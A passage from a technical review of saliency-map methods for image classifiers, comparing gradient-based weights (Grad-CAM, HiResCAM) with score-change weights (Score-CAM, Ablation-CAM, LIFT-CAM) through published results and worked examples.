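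Two of the four methods, Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution, propagate altered gradients back to the pixels and produce sharp images of edges that look nearly the same for every class. The other two multiply these images, pixel by pixel, by the enlarged Grad-CAM map, so none of the four is plain Grad-CAM.

| Method | Correct category |
|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 44.44% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% |
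| Deconvolution | 53.33% |
| Deconvolution Grad-CAM | 61.23% |

Selvaraju and colleagues also write that Guided Grad-CAM was the best of all four, so one of the two identical figures may be a mistake.

Workers had two options, so guessing would give 50%. Guided Grad-CAM is only 11 points above that, and workers who saw Guided Backpropagation did worse than guessing. Ratings of the same picture are not independent, so the uncertainty is hard to state exactly. The standard error is about 1.8 points if all 810 ratings per method are treated as independent, and about 5.3 points if only the 90 pairs are (own calculation). Even with the larger error, the result for Guided Grad-CAM is probably better than chance.

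The improvement over the edge drawings must come from the Grad-CAM map, so the test is fair evidence that gradient weights carry information about the class. But the test compares them only with pixel gradients, so it cannot support the claim that they separate classes better than score-change weights do.

In a second experiment, on trust, Selvaraju and colleagues asked 54 workers to compare visualisations from VGG16 and the less accurate AlexNet, using only pictures that both networks had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favour VGG16, the average rating was 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. The workers could apparently tell which network was better, but their ratings don't show that the maps described either network correctly.

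### The comparison with occlusion

To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared each map with an occlusion map. They covered patches of the image, recorded how much the class score changed for each, and calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the brightness of the map. They averaged the correlations over 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007.

| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
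|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |

Grad-CAM did better than these three methods, and Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that it is more faithful than all existing methods. But all the correlations are low. A correlation of 0.254 means that the order of the patches in one map accounts for only about 6% of the variation in their order in the other (own calculation).

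Some of the disagreement may come from the occlusion maps. Covered patches look unnatural, and the result depends on their size. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and considered 35 a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness, which is a judgement about appearance. Many patches also lie on background that hardly affects the score, so their ranking may be mostly noise. Still, occlusion measures real score changes, so anyone who judges faithfulness by such changes had reason to doubt gradient weights from the start.

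The paper also describes a network trained to tell doctors from nurses. It did well on pictures from the search engine that had supplied its training data, but reached only 82% accuracy on other pictures. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and 78% of the training pictures of doctors showed men, while 93% of those of nurses showed women. After Selvaraju and colleagues added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, accuracy rose to 90%. The maps had apparently highlighted features the network used, although a balanced training set would probably have improved accuracy whatever the maps showed.

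### Tiny changes and saturation

The slope of the score at the current image may differ greatly from its slope a short distance away. Suppose a channel with the value x = 5 adds ReLU(x − 3) to the logit. The slope at 5 is 1, which suggests that removing the channel would lower the logit by 5. The actual drop is 2, because the channel's contribution reaches zero when x falls to 3 (own calculation). The Score-CAM paper later used a mismatch between gradient weights and real effects to argue for measuring score changes instead.

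Saturation is the extreme case. If a channel's contribution rises with its value x up to 3 and then stays flat, the slope at x = 4 is zero. Grad-CAM then gives the channel no weight, although removing it would lower the score by 3 points (own calculation).

*Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) describes the saturation problem for a network whose output is close to its maximum, such as a score of 100% for one class. This applies to class probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Selvaraju and colleagues defined Grad-CAM using the logit, which has no upper limit, so the problem should be worse in software that differentiates the probability instead. Saturation can still occur inside the network when the logit is used, because a ReLU passes on no gradient while its input is negative.

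One fix is to average the gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) follows this path in steps and collects the gradient at each one. In the two examples above, the average slope between 0 and the current value is 0.4 for the first channel and 0.75 for the second. Multiplying these slopes by the current values, 5 and 4, gives the correct losses, 2 and 3 (own calculation). The method is slower than Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. On 100 images with a ResNet-50, it took 54.8 milliseconds per image with 20 steps, while the other two each took 11.3.

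Path methods have their own difficulties. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020), Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues studied the pixel-level technique behind this repair and found that the saturated stretches of the path, where the output barely changes, contribute disproportionately to the result. The choice of baseline is another weakness. In *Expected Grad-CAM* (2024), Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues criticise how earlier repairs handle this choice, and propose a method that averages over perturbations adapted to the data. In *Not All CAMs Are Complete* (2026), Buono and colleagues defend that method with the principle of completeness, which requires the parts of an explanation to add up to the change in score between the baseline and the image. They argue that merely averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image violates this principle.

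### What averaging over cells discards

Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each channel, which discards where in the channel the gradient was high, so even a correct gradient for every cell would not make it faithful. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, point out that multiplying a channel by one number preserves its pattern, or exactly reverses it if the number is negative. They illustrate this with a small grid in which multiplying each cell by its own gradient would shrink some cells or change their sign, while Grad-CAM reproduces the channel's pattern.

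An example that works the same way (own calculation) is a network with one channel of four cells and one fully connected layer, which multiplies each cell by a separate weight. These weights are also the gradients, and their average is 1.

| Cell | Channel value | Gradient | Real contribution to the logit | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Top right | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
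| Bottom left | 2 | −2 | −4 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The Grad-CAM map is brightest at the top right, which has no influence on the logit, and faintest at the top left, which has the most influence. It also highlights the bottom left, which lowers the logit.

HiResCAM skips the average and multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

L^c = ReLU( Σ_k (∂y^c/∂A^k) ⊙ A^k )

where ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell. In the example this gives the column of real contributions, with the −4 set to zero. Draelos and Carin prove that it does so for the last convolutional layer of every network that ends in a single fully connected layer.

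The proof favours HiResCAM over Grad-CAM only in networks that have one fully connected layer and don't average each channel before it. VGG16 ends in three fully connected layers, so the proof doesn't apply. Standard ResNets and DenseNets average each channel before their final layer, which makes the gradient equal in all cells of a channel, so the two methods give identical maps. The loss of position therefore cannot explain any fault of Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet. To compare the two methods, Draelos and Carin had to modify a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to have one fully connected layer and no averaging.

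*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) concludes that Grad-CAM can violate a fair-credit axiom, under which a part with no effect on the output should receive no credit. This can happen when gradients vary across the grid, as they often do when several layers follow the channels.

On the modified networks, Draelos and Carin measured the distance between each map and the true contributions. The distance was zero for HiResCAM, as the proof requires. Grad-CAM's distance on the ResNet ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes.

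They also showed 250 pairs of maps to online workers and collected 3,750 answers about size, shape and focus. For most classes, the workers judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the named object. For sofas, Grad-CAM was judged more focused in 80% of the answers and HiResCAM in 13%. Grad-CAM also scored slightly higher on a common test, overlap with the outlines of objects (31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet). It did better with both the workers and the test even though its map was provably wrong about the network. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-Off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) likewise argues that Grad-CAM trades faithfulness for smoothness.

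In medicine, such an error could mislead a doctor. Draelos and Carin give examples from chest scans in which a network detected lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, but Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, as if the network had relied on the wrong organ.

### Regions the network cannot use

Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a network similar to VGG16 in which this error can be measured. They permanently set to zero the weights connecting the lowest 9 of the 14 rows of cells to the first fully connected layer. Cells in the upper rows also respond to some pixels further down, so only the lowest 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels (24%) cannot affect the score. The network still ranked the right class among its top five for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

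They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each with an animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the invisible part. In one set, each picture joins two photographs, and the other set consists of generated images of stacked animals. They measured the error by dividing the L2 norm of the map in the invisible part (the square root of the sum of its squared values) by that of the whole map. On their scale of 0 to 100, a faithful map scores 0 and a uniform one about 49 (own calculation).

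| Method | How it sets the weights | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | gradients | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | gradients | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | gradients | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| HiResCAM | gradients, cell by cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | score changes | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | score changes | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | search for weights that keep the score high | 32.7 | 32.0 |
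| Eigen-CAM | main pattern in the channels, ignoring the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |

The gradient is zero in every cell the network does not use, but Grad-CAM averages those zeros into a single weight for the whole channel. Rao and colleagues found the same error with their DiFull grids. Training does not cause it, since Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that for a simple untrained network with more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image has any content, including the half that the network cannot use.

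HiResCAM's perfect score also has a drawback. Its map is blank over the lowest 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image is invisible to the network. The other 37% can still affect the network's output through cells higher up, but the enlarged map shows that influence elsewhere.

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM did better than Grad-CAM by one to three points, but this is small compared with the variation between images, a standard deviation of about 10 points for each method. Both still highlight the invisible part, so replacing gradients with measured score changes does not remove this error.

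## Weights from score changes

The two best-known methods that weight channels by score changes are Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM. Score-CAM hides the parts of the image where a channel is inactive, while Ablation-CAM switches the channel off. Both then use their weights in the same weighted sum as Grad-CAM.

### Score-CAM

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, use each channel as a mask for the image. The calculation has five steps:

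1. Run the network on the image X and store the channels of the chosen layer.
2. Upsample channel k to the size of the image.
3. Apply min-max normalisation, so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1. The result is the mask H^k.
4. Multiply the image by the mask, pixel by pixel, and run the network on the product.
5. Subtract the score of a baseline image X_b.

If f^c is the score of class c and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, the weight is

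w_k^c = f^c(X ⊙ H^k) − f^c(X_b)

The mask is soft, so a pixel with a mask value of 0.4 keeps 40% of its value. The baseline is an input of zeros. Wang and colleagues first subtract the average colour of the training images from every picture, so hidden regions, which fade to zero, turn grey instead of black (own calculation).

In the invented example with fur, snout and whiskers, the whisker mask shows only the cat, the snout mask shows only the dog, and the fur mask shows both. The whiskers should therefore get a higher weight for "cat" than the snout.

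However, the weight depends on where a channel is active, not on the pattern it responds to. Suppose a fourth channel is active on the cat's face because it responds to something typical of foxes, and it lowers the "cat" logit. Its mask looks like the whisker mask, so Score-CAM gives both channels the same weight, although only the whisker channel supports the class (own calculation).

The definition above also differs from the algorithm that Wang and colleagues print. The algorithm takes logits, subtracts the baseline and passes the results through a softmax over the channels, so that the weights add up to 1:

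w_k^c = exp(S_k) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

where S_k is the logit for mask k minus the baseline logit. Subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change a softmax, so the baseline has no effect on the weights. They are also all positive, which means that no channel can count against a class, as in Grad-CAM++ (own calculation). Under the definition, by contrast, a channel gets a negative weight if its masked image scores below the baseline.

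The softmax seems to help the maps distinguish classes. Wang and colleagues found that raw logits gave a "cat" map covering both animals in a picture of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, while values after softmax separated them. They don't say whether this softmax ran over classes or over channels. A softmax over classes would make the cat's score depend on the dog's logit, whereas a softmax over channels would only exaggerate the differences between masks. In another picture, the maps separated a bull mastiff from a tiger cat even though the network gave "tiger cat" a probability of only 0.2%, a case in which Li and colleagues would expect score-change weights to struggle.

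### The "false confidence" example

Wang and colleagues justify their method with an experiment on Grad-CAM. They picked channels at random, used each as a mask on the image, and recorded how much the target score rose above the blank baseline's score. They show three channels with Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The first, which covered the head, raised the score the least despite having the highest weight. They call this false confidence and suggest that it comes from averaging gradients and from gradients vanishing inside the network.

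The example shows that the two kinds of weight can rank channels differently, but it is weaker evidence that Grad-CAM is wrong. Wang and colleagues write that such cases are easy to find but don't count how often they occur.

The comparison also involves two different quantities. A Grad-CAM weight is the effect per unit of activation, and Grad-CAM multiplies it by the channel's activation to produce the map. If the channel with weight 0.035 peaks at 1 and the one with weight 0.021 peaks at 10, their peak contributions to the map are 0.035 and 0.21, so the channel with the lower weight has a peak contribution six times as large (own calculation). Min-max normalisation removes this difference in activation strength from the masks.

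Masks could rank the channels differently from gradient weights, even in the networks of Zhou and colleagues, where gradient weights account for the logit exactly. This is because masking the image changes every channel at once, not just the one being tested.

### Score-CAM's original results

The main test used VGG16 and 2,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set. Wang and colleagues report these figures.

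| Method | Average drop | Average increase | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 47.8% | 19.6% | 0.357 | 0.089 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.5% | 18.9% | 0.346 | 0.082 |
| Score-CAM | 31.5% | 30.6% | 0.386 | 0.077 |

The test behind the first two columns muted half of each image's pixels for every method, which limits the advantage of broad maps. This makes the 16-point gap in average drop more convincing. But Score-CAM sets its weights with almost the same test, so the comparison may favour it. The overall scores are closer, at 0.309 for Score-CAM and 0.268 for Grad-CAM (own calculation).

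On 500 images, each with a single annotated box and a fairly small object, Score-CAM also placed 63.7% of its map's total value inside the box, compared with 48.1% for Grad-CAM. Wang and colleagues add that Score-CAM can locate objects well even when the network classifies badly, although the maps become less noisy as accuracy improves. They present this as useful for debugging, but it is also a reason not to take good localisation as proof of faithfulness, since a network that classifies badly may not be using the object much.

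### Ablation-CAM

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, work inside the network. Their method stores the channels, sets all cells of channel k to zero, and runs the remaining layers to get a new score, y_k^c. The weight is the fall in score as a share of the original:

w_k^c = (y^c − y_k^c) / y^c

If the logit falls from 20 to 18, the weight is 0.1. If it rises to 21, the weight is −0.05, so a channel can count against a class. The division by y^c is the same for every channel, so it has no effect once the map is rescaled, unless the logit is negative, in which case it reverses the sign of every weight (own calculation).

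A ReLU layer often outputs zero, so zero is a reasonable value for a missing pattern. By zeroing channels, Ablation-CAM avoids images with large grey areas, although one zeroed channel among hundreds of unchanged ones may still be an unusual combination.

In their own evaluation on ImageNet validation images, Desai and Ramaswamy kept the same share of pixels for both methods, starting with the most salient. The table gives the average drop in class probability.

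| Network | Pixels kept | Ablation-CAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 30% | 38.85% | 43.36% |
| VGG16 | 50% | 34.45% | 40.28% |
| AlexNet | 20% | 76.38% | 80.65% |
| AlexNet | 50% | 76.62% | 80.42% |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 31.01% | 31.70% |

Ablation-CAM scored consistently but moderately better than Grad-CAM on VGG16 and AlexNet. On ResNet-50 the two methods were nearly equal, with Grad-CAM slightly ahead in average increase (29.93% to 29.70%). Desai and Ramaswamy expected this because ResNet-50 lacks the stack of fully connected layers found in VGG16. Without that stack, the gradient exactly predicts the effect of removing a channel.

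The two maps still differ on such a network because Ablation-CAM's weight already includes the strength of the channel's activation, and the map then multiplies that weight by the activation again. If two channels have the same learned weight but one is twice as active, the more active channel counts twice as much in the Grad-CAM map and four times as much in the Ablation-CAM map (own calculation). The Ablation-CAM map therefore generally doesn't add up to the channels' contribution to the logit, even though each of its weights comes from a measurement.

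In the same evaluation, Grad-CAM++ did much worse than Grad-CAM on VGG16, with an average drop of 60.01% when 30% of the pixels remained. Desai and Ramaswamy attribute its better results in the original Grad-CAM++ paper to its maps marking larger areas.

They also show five VOC photographs for which the network's class output is saturated. In the four that contain two classes, Grad-CAM also highlights the other class, while Ablation-CAM separates the two better. This is the opposite of the usual claim about class discriminability, but a few selected pictures can't show how common it is.

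### The number of forward passes

The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 channels. Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass per image, however many channels there are. Score-CAM needs 514 forward passes per image: one to get the channels, 512 for the masked images and one for the baseline. Testing Score-CAM on 2,000 images takes about a million passes (own calculation).

Ablation-CAM needs one full pass and 512 partial ones. The full pass already computes the channels, so each partial pass can start after the last convolutional layer and skip all the convolutions. The number of passes is almost the same as for Score-CAM, but they can require much less computation. The reduction is smaller for an early layer, because most of the network comes after it.

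Processing many masked images in one batch saves time but does not reduce the amount of computation. Some later methods reduce it by handling channels in groups, as Group-CAM does when it creates its masks.

### Channels that interact

Changing one channel at a time can mislead when channels depend on each other. Suppose two channels respond to whiskers, and either one is enough to add 3 points to the "cat" logit. Removing one changes nothing because the other remains, so Ablation-CAM gives both a weight of zero. If the 3 points instead require both channels, removing either one lowers the logit by 3, and the two drops add up to 6, twice the real contribution. The table compares this with keeping one channel and removing the other (own calculation).

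| How the channels combine | Effect of keeping only one | Effect of removing only one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

The last column uses an idea from game theory. A Shapley value divides the winnings of a team among its players by adding the players one at a time, noting how much each adds on arrival, and averaging over every possible order. Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, treat the channels as players and the logit as the winnings. A channel that hasn't joined yet is set to zero. With N channels, the weight is

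w_k^c = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [ y^c(S ∪ {k}) − y^c(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of channels without k, |S| is the number of channels in the set, and y^c(S) is the logit when only those channels are active. The weights add up to the difference between the full logit and the logit with every channel at zero. Ablation-CAM's weights do not.

Trying every set of channels to compute these values exactly is infeasible for VGG16, because 512 channels form about 10^154 sets (own calculation). Jung and Oh first estimated the values from randomly chosen orders of the channels. On PASCAL VOC, the average drop fell from 22.93% with one order to 17.53% with 10 and 16.71% with 100, which suggests that better estimates give better maps. But 100 orders require about 51,200 evaluations per image (own calculation).

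LIFT-CAM, their practical method, replaces these runs with a single backward pass using the older technique DeepLIFT. An ordinary backward pass multiplies by the slope of each ReLU at its current input. DeepLIFT instead multiplies by the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from a reference state, which here is every channel at zero. In the earlier saturation example, the slope was zero, but this ratio is 3/4, which gives the correct loss of 3 (own calculation). LIFT-CAM sums these contributions over all cells of a channel to get the channel's weight.

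Jung and Oh prove that this gives the exact Shapley values if everything after the chosen layer is linear, as in a ResNet. For VGG16, it only approximates them. They compare each method's weights with an estimate of the Shapley values from 10,000 orders, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of weights are proportional. The table gives these similarities for 500 ImageNet images and the results of the usual tests for 1,000 images, all on VGG16.

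| Method | Similarity to Shapley values | Average drop | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 | 31.89% | 0.443 | 0.089 |
| Score-CAM | 0.195 | 29.91% | 0.435 | 0.100 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 | 29.41% | 0.469 | 0.087 |
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 | 29.15% | 0.471 | 0.087 |

Score-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM in the 2019 paper mostly disappears here. Score-CAM is still slightly ahead in average drop, but behind in insertion and deletion. The network and image source were the same as in the original test, so the reversal probably comes from details of the procedure or the sample. Li and colleagues later found Score-CAM narrowly ahead in overall score, which suggests the real difference between the two methods on VGG16 is small.

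Score-CAM's weights are also further from the Shapley values than any of the gradient weights Jung and Oh tested. This makes sense if a mask measures a region rather than the pattern in it. The two score-change methods evidently measure very different things, so results for one are weak evidence about the other.

Grad-CAM's low similarity to the Shapley values is weaker evidence against it than it appears, because Shapley values include the strength of each channel and gradient weights do not. Grad-CAM would usually score below 1 even on a network where its map accounts for the logit perfectly (own calculation). LIFT-CAM, like Ablation-CAM, multiplies by the channel's strength twice.

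Ablation-CAM's similarity of 0.972 suggests that interactions between channels are usually a minor problem in the last layer of VGG16 trained on ImageNet. Its similarity was lower on VOC and COCO, at 0.888 and 0.908, compared with 0.918 and 0.924 for LIFT-CAM. LIFT-CAM's main advantage is therefore speed. It also shares features with both gradient-based and perturbation-based weights, because it uses a backward pass to estimate the effect of large changes.

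Shapley values have limits too. The two whisker channels get 1.5 points each whether either is enough or both are necessary, so the weights don't show a difference that might matter to someone studying the network. Most of the sets in the formula also leave out a large share of the channels, a state that probably no photograph would produce. *Shap-CAM* (2022) also bases its weights on Shapley values, while Li and colleagues handle similar channels by switching them in groups.

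### How the mask changes the result

Mitra, Sukul and colleagues (2025), in *ScoreCAM++*, keep the basic design of Score-CAM but replace min-max normalisation with tanh, a function that rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1:

tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x))

The 2024 preprint *Reliable or Deceptive?* applies tanh twice, first to the masks and then to the channels in the final sum. It argues that tanh increases the contrast between important and unimportant regions. For channels without negative values, tanh often reduces this contrast. The table shows the mask values for a strong channel and a weak one with the same pattern (own calculation).

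| Channel values | Min-max normalisation | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 10 | 0, 0.10, 0.20, 1 | 0, 0.76, 0.96, 1.00 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1 | 0, 0.10, 0.20, 1 | 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.76 |

Min-max normalisation makes the two masks identical, so the weight cannot reflect how strongly the channel responded. Tanh preserves some of that information, but it also raises the strong channel's middle values almost to the peak, which leaves much more of the image visible.

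The average drop fell sharply in the preprint's results on ImageNet. The last row is for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Network | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | ScoreCAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9.77% | 8.48% | 4.17% |
| VGG-19 | 12.51% | 12.75% | 7.28% |
| Vision transformer | 48.99% | 19.31% | 6.52% |

On VGG-19, ordinary Score-CAM was no better than Grad-CAM, so the choice of normalisation mattered more than the choice between gradients and score changes. In one test, replacing tanh with other functions raised the average drop from 4.27% to between 6.04% (sigmoid) and 8.97% (Swish).

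Much of this improvement comes from applying tanh a second time, to the final sum, rather than from measuring scores. With tanh only in the masks, the average drop on VGG-19 was 9.76%. Adding it to the final sum reduced the drop to 4.28%. The main comparison gives 7.28% for what appears to be the same method, so figures from different tables in the preprint are only roughly comparable. The second tanh changes how the finished map weights strong and weak cells, and it could be added to Grad-CAM just as easily.

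Broader maps may explain part of the gain, since they tend to score better on average drop. Mitra and colleagues reply that Augmented Grad-CAM++, another method in their comparison, marks larger regions but has a worse average drop, which shows that size alone is not enough. In a second test, they removed the marked regions and measured how far the logit fell, with a larger fall counting as better. ScoreCAM++ came first with 9.65, followed by Augmented Grad-CAM++ with 9.08, while Score-CAM had 7.89. Marking larger regions may therefore improve scores on this test too. The preprint reports neither insertion and deletion areas nor the average size of the maps, which would help to settle the question.

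## Why the two kinds of weight disagree

Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM can give the same channel very different weights, even for the same network and picture. This is partly because the effect of removing a channel depends on how active the channel is, while a gradient gives only the effect per unit of activation. The weights can also differ because some methods explain the logit and others the class probability, so a comparison of gradients with score changes may also be a comparison of two different scores.

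### From a gradient to the effect of removal

To remove channel k gradually, multiply all its cells by a number t and lower t from 1 to 0, while the other channels keep their values. At every step the gradient gives the rate at which the logit changes, and adding up the small changes gives the total loss (own calculation):

y^c(with channel k) − y^c(without it) = ∫_0^1 Σ_(i,j) A^k_(i,j) · g_(i,j)(t) dt

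Here g_(i,j)(t) is the gradient at cell (i,j) when the channel has strength t. Ablation-CAM measures the left side and divides it by y^c. Grad-CAM uses only the gradient at t = 1, averages it over the cells and leaves out the factor A^k. A removal weight is therefore also a gradient, but accumulated over the whole path from t = 1 to t = 0 and multiplied by the activation.

In the networks of Zhou and colleagues, with m_k as the mean activation of channel k and b^c as a constant, the logit is

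y^c = Σ_k w_k^c m_k + b^c

Removing channel k lowers this logit by w_k^c m_k, whereas the Grad-CAM weight is proportional to w_k^c alone. Removing a channel with a learned weight of 2 and a mean of 0.5 lowers the logit by 1, as does removing a channel with a weight of 0.5 and a mean of 2. Both methods describe the network correctly, but Ablation-CAM gives the two channels equal weight, while Grad-CAM gives the first four times the weight of the second (own calculation).

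When more layers follow the channels, as in VGG16, the two weights can also disagree because the gradient changes as the channel is reduced to zero, as in the saturation examples, or because it varies from cell to cell. The four-cell grid used earlier to compare Grad-CAM with HiResCAM shows the effect of variation between cells. The channel's mean was 2.5 and the mean gradient was 1, so the predicted loss from the averages is 10 points over four cells. The actual loss was 4, because the gradient was highest where the channel was weakest (own calculation).

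*Integrated Grad-CAM* accounts for the changing gradient by following a path, along which it fades the whole image, rather than a single channel, towards a baseline. The result is the average of the Grad-CAM maps for the faded copies. All channels change together along that path, so the weights do not measure the effect of removing any one channel.

It is also possible to estimate the removal effect from the current point alone, using the second derivative. For a score f that depends on one activation x,

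f(x) − f(0) ≈ x f′(x) − ½ x² f″(x)

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* applies the same expansion to all the cells at once. Its method, ShapleyCAM, needs one more backward pass than Grad-CAM. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a ResNet-50, ShapleyCAM took 40 minutes, Grad-CAM took 30 minutes, and Score-CAM took more than 32 hours. But the correction hardly changed the results. ADCC rose from 78.64% to 78.77%, and the average drop went from 13.84% to 13.85%. One likely reason, which also applies to Grad-CAM++, is that the logit of a ReLU network has almost no second derivative. The correction then captures only the curvature of the softmax, which is part of the class score that ShapleyCAM uses, and misses the kinks inside the network (own calculation).

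### Explanations fitted to different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put this kind of disagreement into a general form. They treat an explanation as a simple model g, usually a linear one, that imitates the network f around one input x_0. The best imitation is

g* = argmin_g E_ξ [ ℓ(f, g, x_0, ξ) ]

where ξ is a random alteration of the input, E_ξ the average over such alterations, and ℓ the mismatch between f and g. The set of alterations and their probabilities make up the neighbourhood. Han and colleagues show that eight well-known methods solve this problem and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of mismatch. Plain gradients match the slope of f under vanishingly small noise. Occlusion matches its outputs when features are set to zero one at a time.

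For a linear model with weights w, gradients return w, while occlusion returns w multiplied by the input. The weights w_k^c and w_k^c m_k differ in the same way. But some of the eight methods don't follow this split between gradients and perturbations. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path to zero but returns w times the input, as occlusion does. C-LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for slightly noisy inputs, returns w, like a gradient.

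Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the distance between the network and the class of simple models, meaning the largest error that the best simple model makes on any input. For any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least d. They prove this by finding an input on which the explanation does badly and constructing a neighbourhood that contains it. If the network is linear, d is zero, so the theorem rules nothing out.

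The theorem shows only that a bad neighbourhood exists, and it might be one of no practical interest. The experiments are more informative. For 100 test cases, Han and colleagues changed the features that each method ranked as unimportant and measured how far the prediction moved. When they set those features to zero, occlusion and Integrated Gradients were among the best methods. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies, did best. They conclude that the alterations used in a test directly determine which methods do well.

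The claim that score-change weights are more faithful may depend on the test used. Deletion and average drop both measure the effect of large changes, similar to those Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM use to compute their weights. A test that adds only slight noise might favour gradient-based weights.

These results may not carry over to heat maps, because Han and colleagues used two tables of numbers, on life expectancy and home loans, instead of photographs, and they list Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ among the methods that fall outside their framework. The results still apply to a network with average pooling and one linear layer if the channel means count as the inputs, because the Grad-CAM weight is then a plain gradient and the Ablation-CAM weight is an occlusion (own calculation). Jung and Oh similarly treat a class activation map as a linear function of which channels are present.

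Removing a feature can also be less informative than changing it slightly. Han and colleagues give the example of a sine function. If a feature contributes sin(wx) and wx is a multiple of π, its contribution is zero whether the feature is present or removed. Occlusion then produces no change even though the slope at x is at its steepest, which is the reverse of saturation.

A later paper, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), casts more doubt on both kinds of explanation. It argues that an explanation of a single input reveals nothing tangible about a complex decision function without added assumptions, such as that the function is simple or that the explanation stays similar for nearby inputs. On this view, without such assumptions, we cannot infer how the network treats one photograph from the gradient or removal effect for another.

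### A network with three channels

A small network with three channels, average pooling, one linear layer and two classes shows how much the disagreement between the weights depends on the class score. All the figures for this network were calculated for this report.

| Channel | Mean activation | Weight for "dog" | Weight for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog face | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Cat face | 1 | 0 | 3 |
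| Fur | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The logits are 9 for "dog" and 4 for "cat", so the probability of "cat" is 0.0067, about the same as in Li and colleagues' photograph. The next table shows the results of removing one channel at a time.

| Channel removed | Dog logit | Cat logit | Cat probability | Fall in cat probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 4 | 0.0067 | |
| Dog face | 1 | 4 | 0.9526 | −0.946 |
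| Cat face | 9 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0064 |
| Fur | 8 | 3 | 0.0067 | 0 |

The signs in the last column are right for separating the classes. The dog's face counts heavily against "cat", the cat's face counts for it, and fur has no effect because it supports both classes equally. A map made from these raw weights would mark only the cat.

A method that blends two kinds of weight first has to bring them to a common scale. FD-CAM does this with min-max normalisation, which gives the following weights for "cat".

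| Weight before normalisation | Dog face | Cat face | Fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the logit | 0 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Fall in the logit | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Gradient of the probability | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Fall in the probability | 0 | 1 | 0.993 |

When the weights are falls in probability, fur counts almost as much as the cat's face, because the large negative value for the dog's face stretches the scale until 0 and 0.0064 are next to each other at the top. If three quarters of the fur is on the dog, the "cat" map is as bright on the dog as on the cat. When the weights are logit gradients, the dog is less than a quarter as bright as the cat.

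Switching from a gradient to a removal raises fur's weight from 0.17 to 0.33 when the score is the logit. The weight reaches 0.993 only when a large change is scored by the probability and then normalised. Part of the supposed weakness of score-change weights therefore comes from how a method scores and rescales the changes rather than from perturbation itself.

The problem also affects only the unlikely class. For "dog", the same procedure gives 1 for the dog's face, 0 for the cat's face and 0.007 for fur, which separates them better than logit gradients do.

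### Are small score changes the problem?

Li and colleagues instead attribute the disagreement to the small score changes of unlikely classes. In the three-channel network, removing the cat's face lowers the cat's probability by only 0.0064, while removing the dog's face lowers the dog's by 0.946, about 150 times as much (own calculation).

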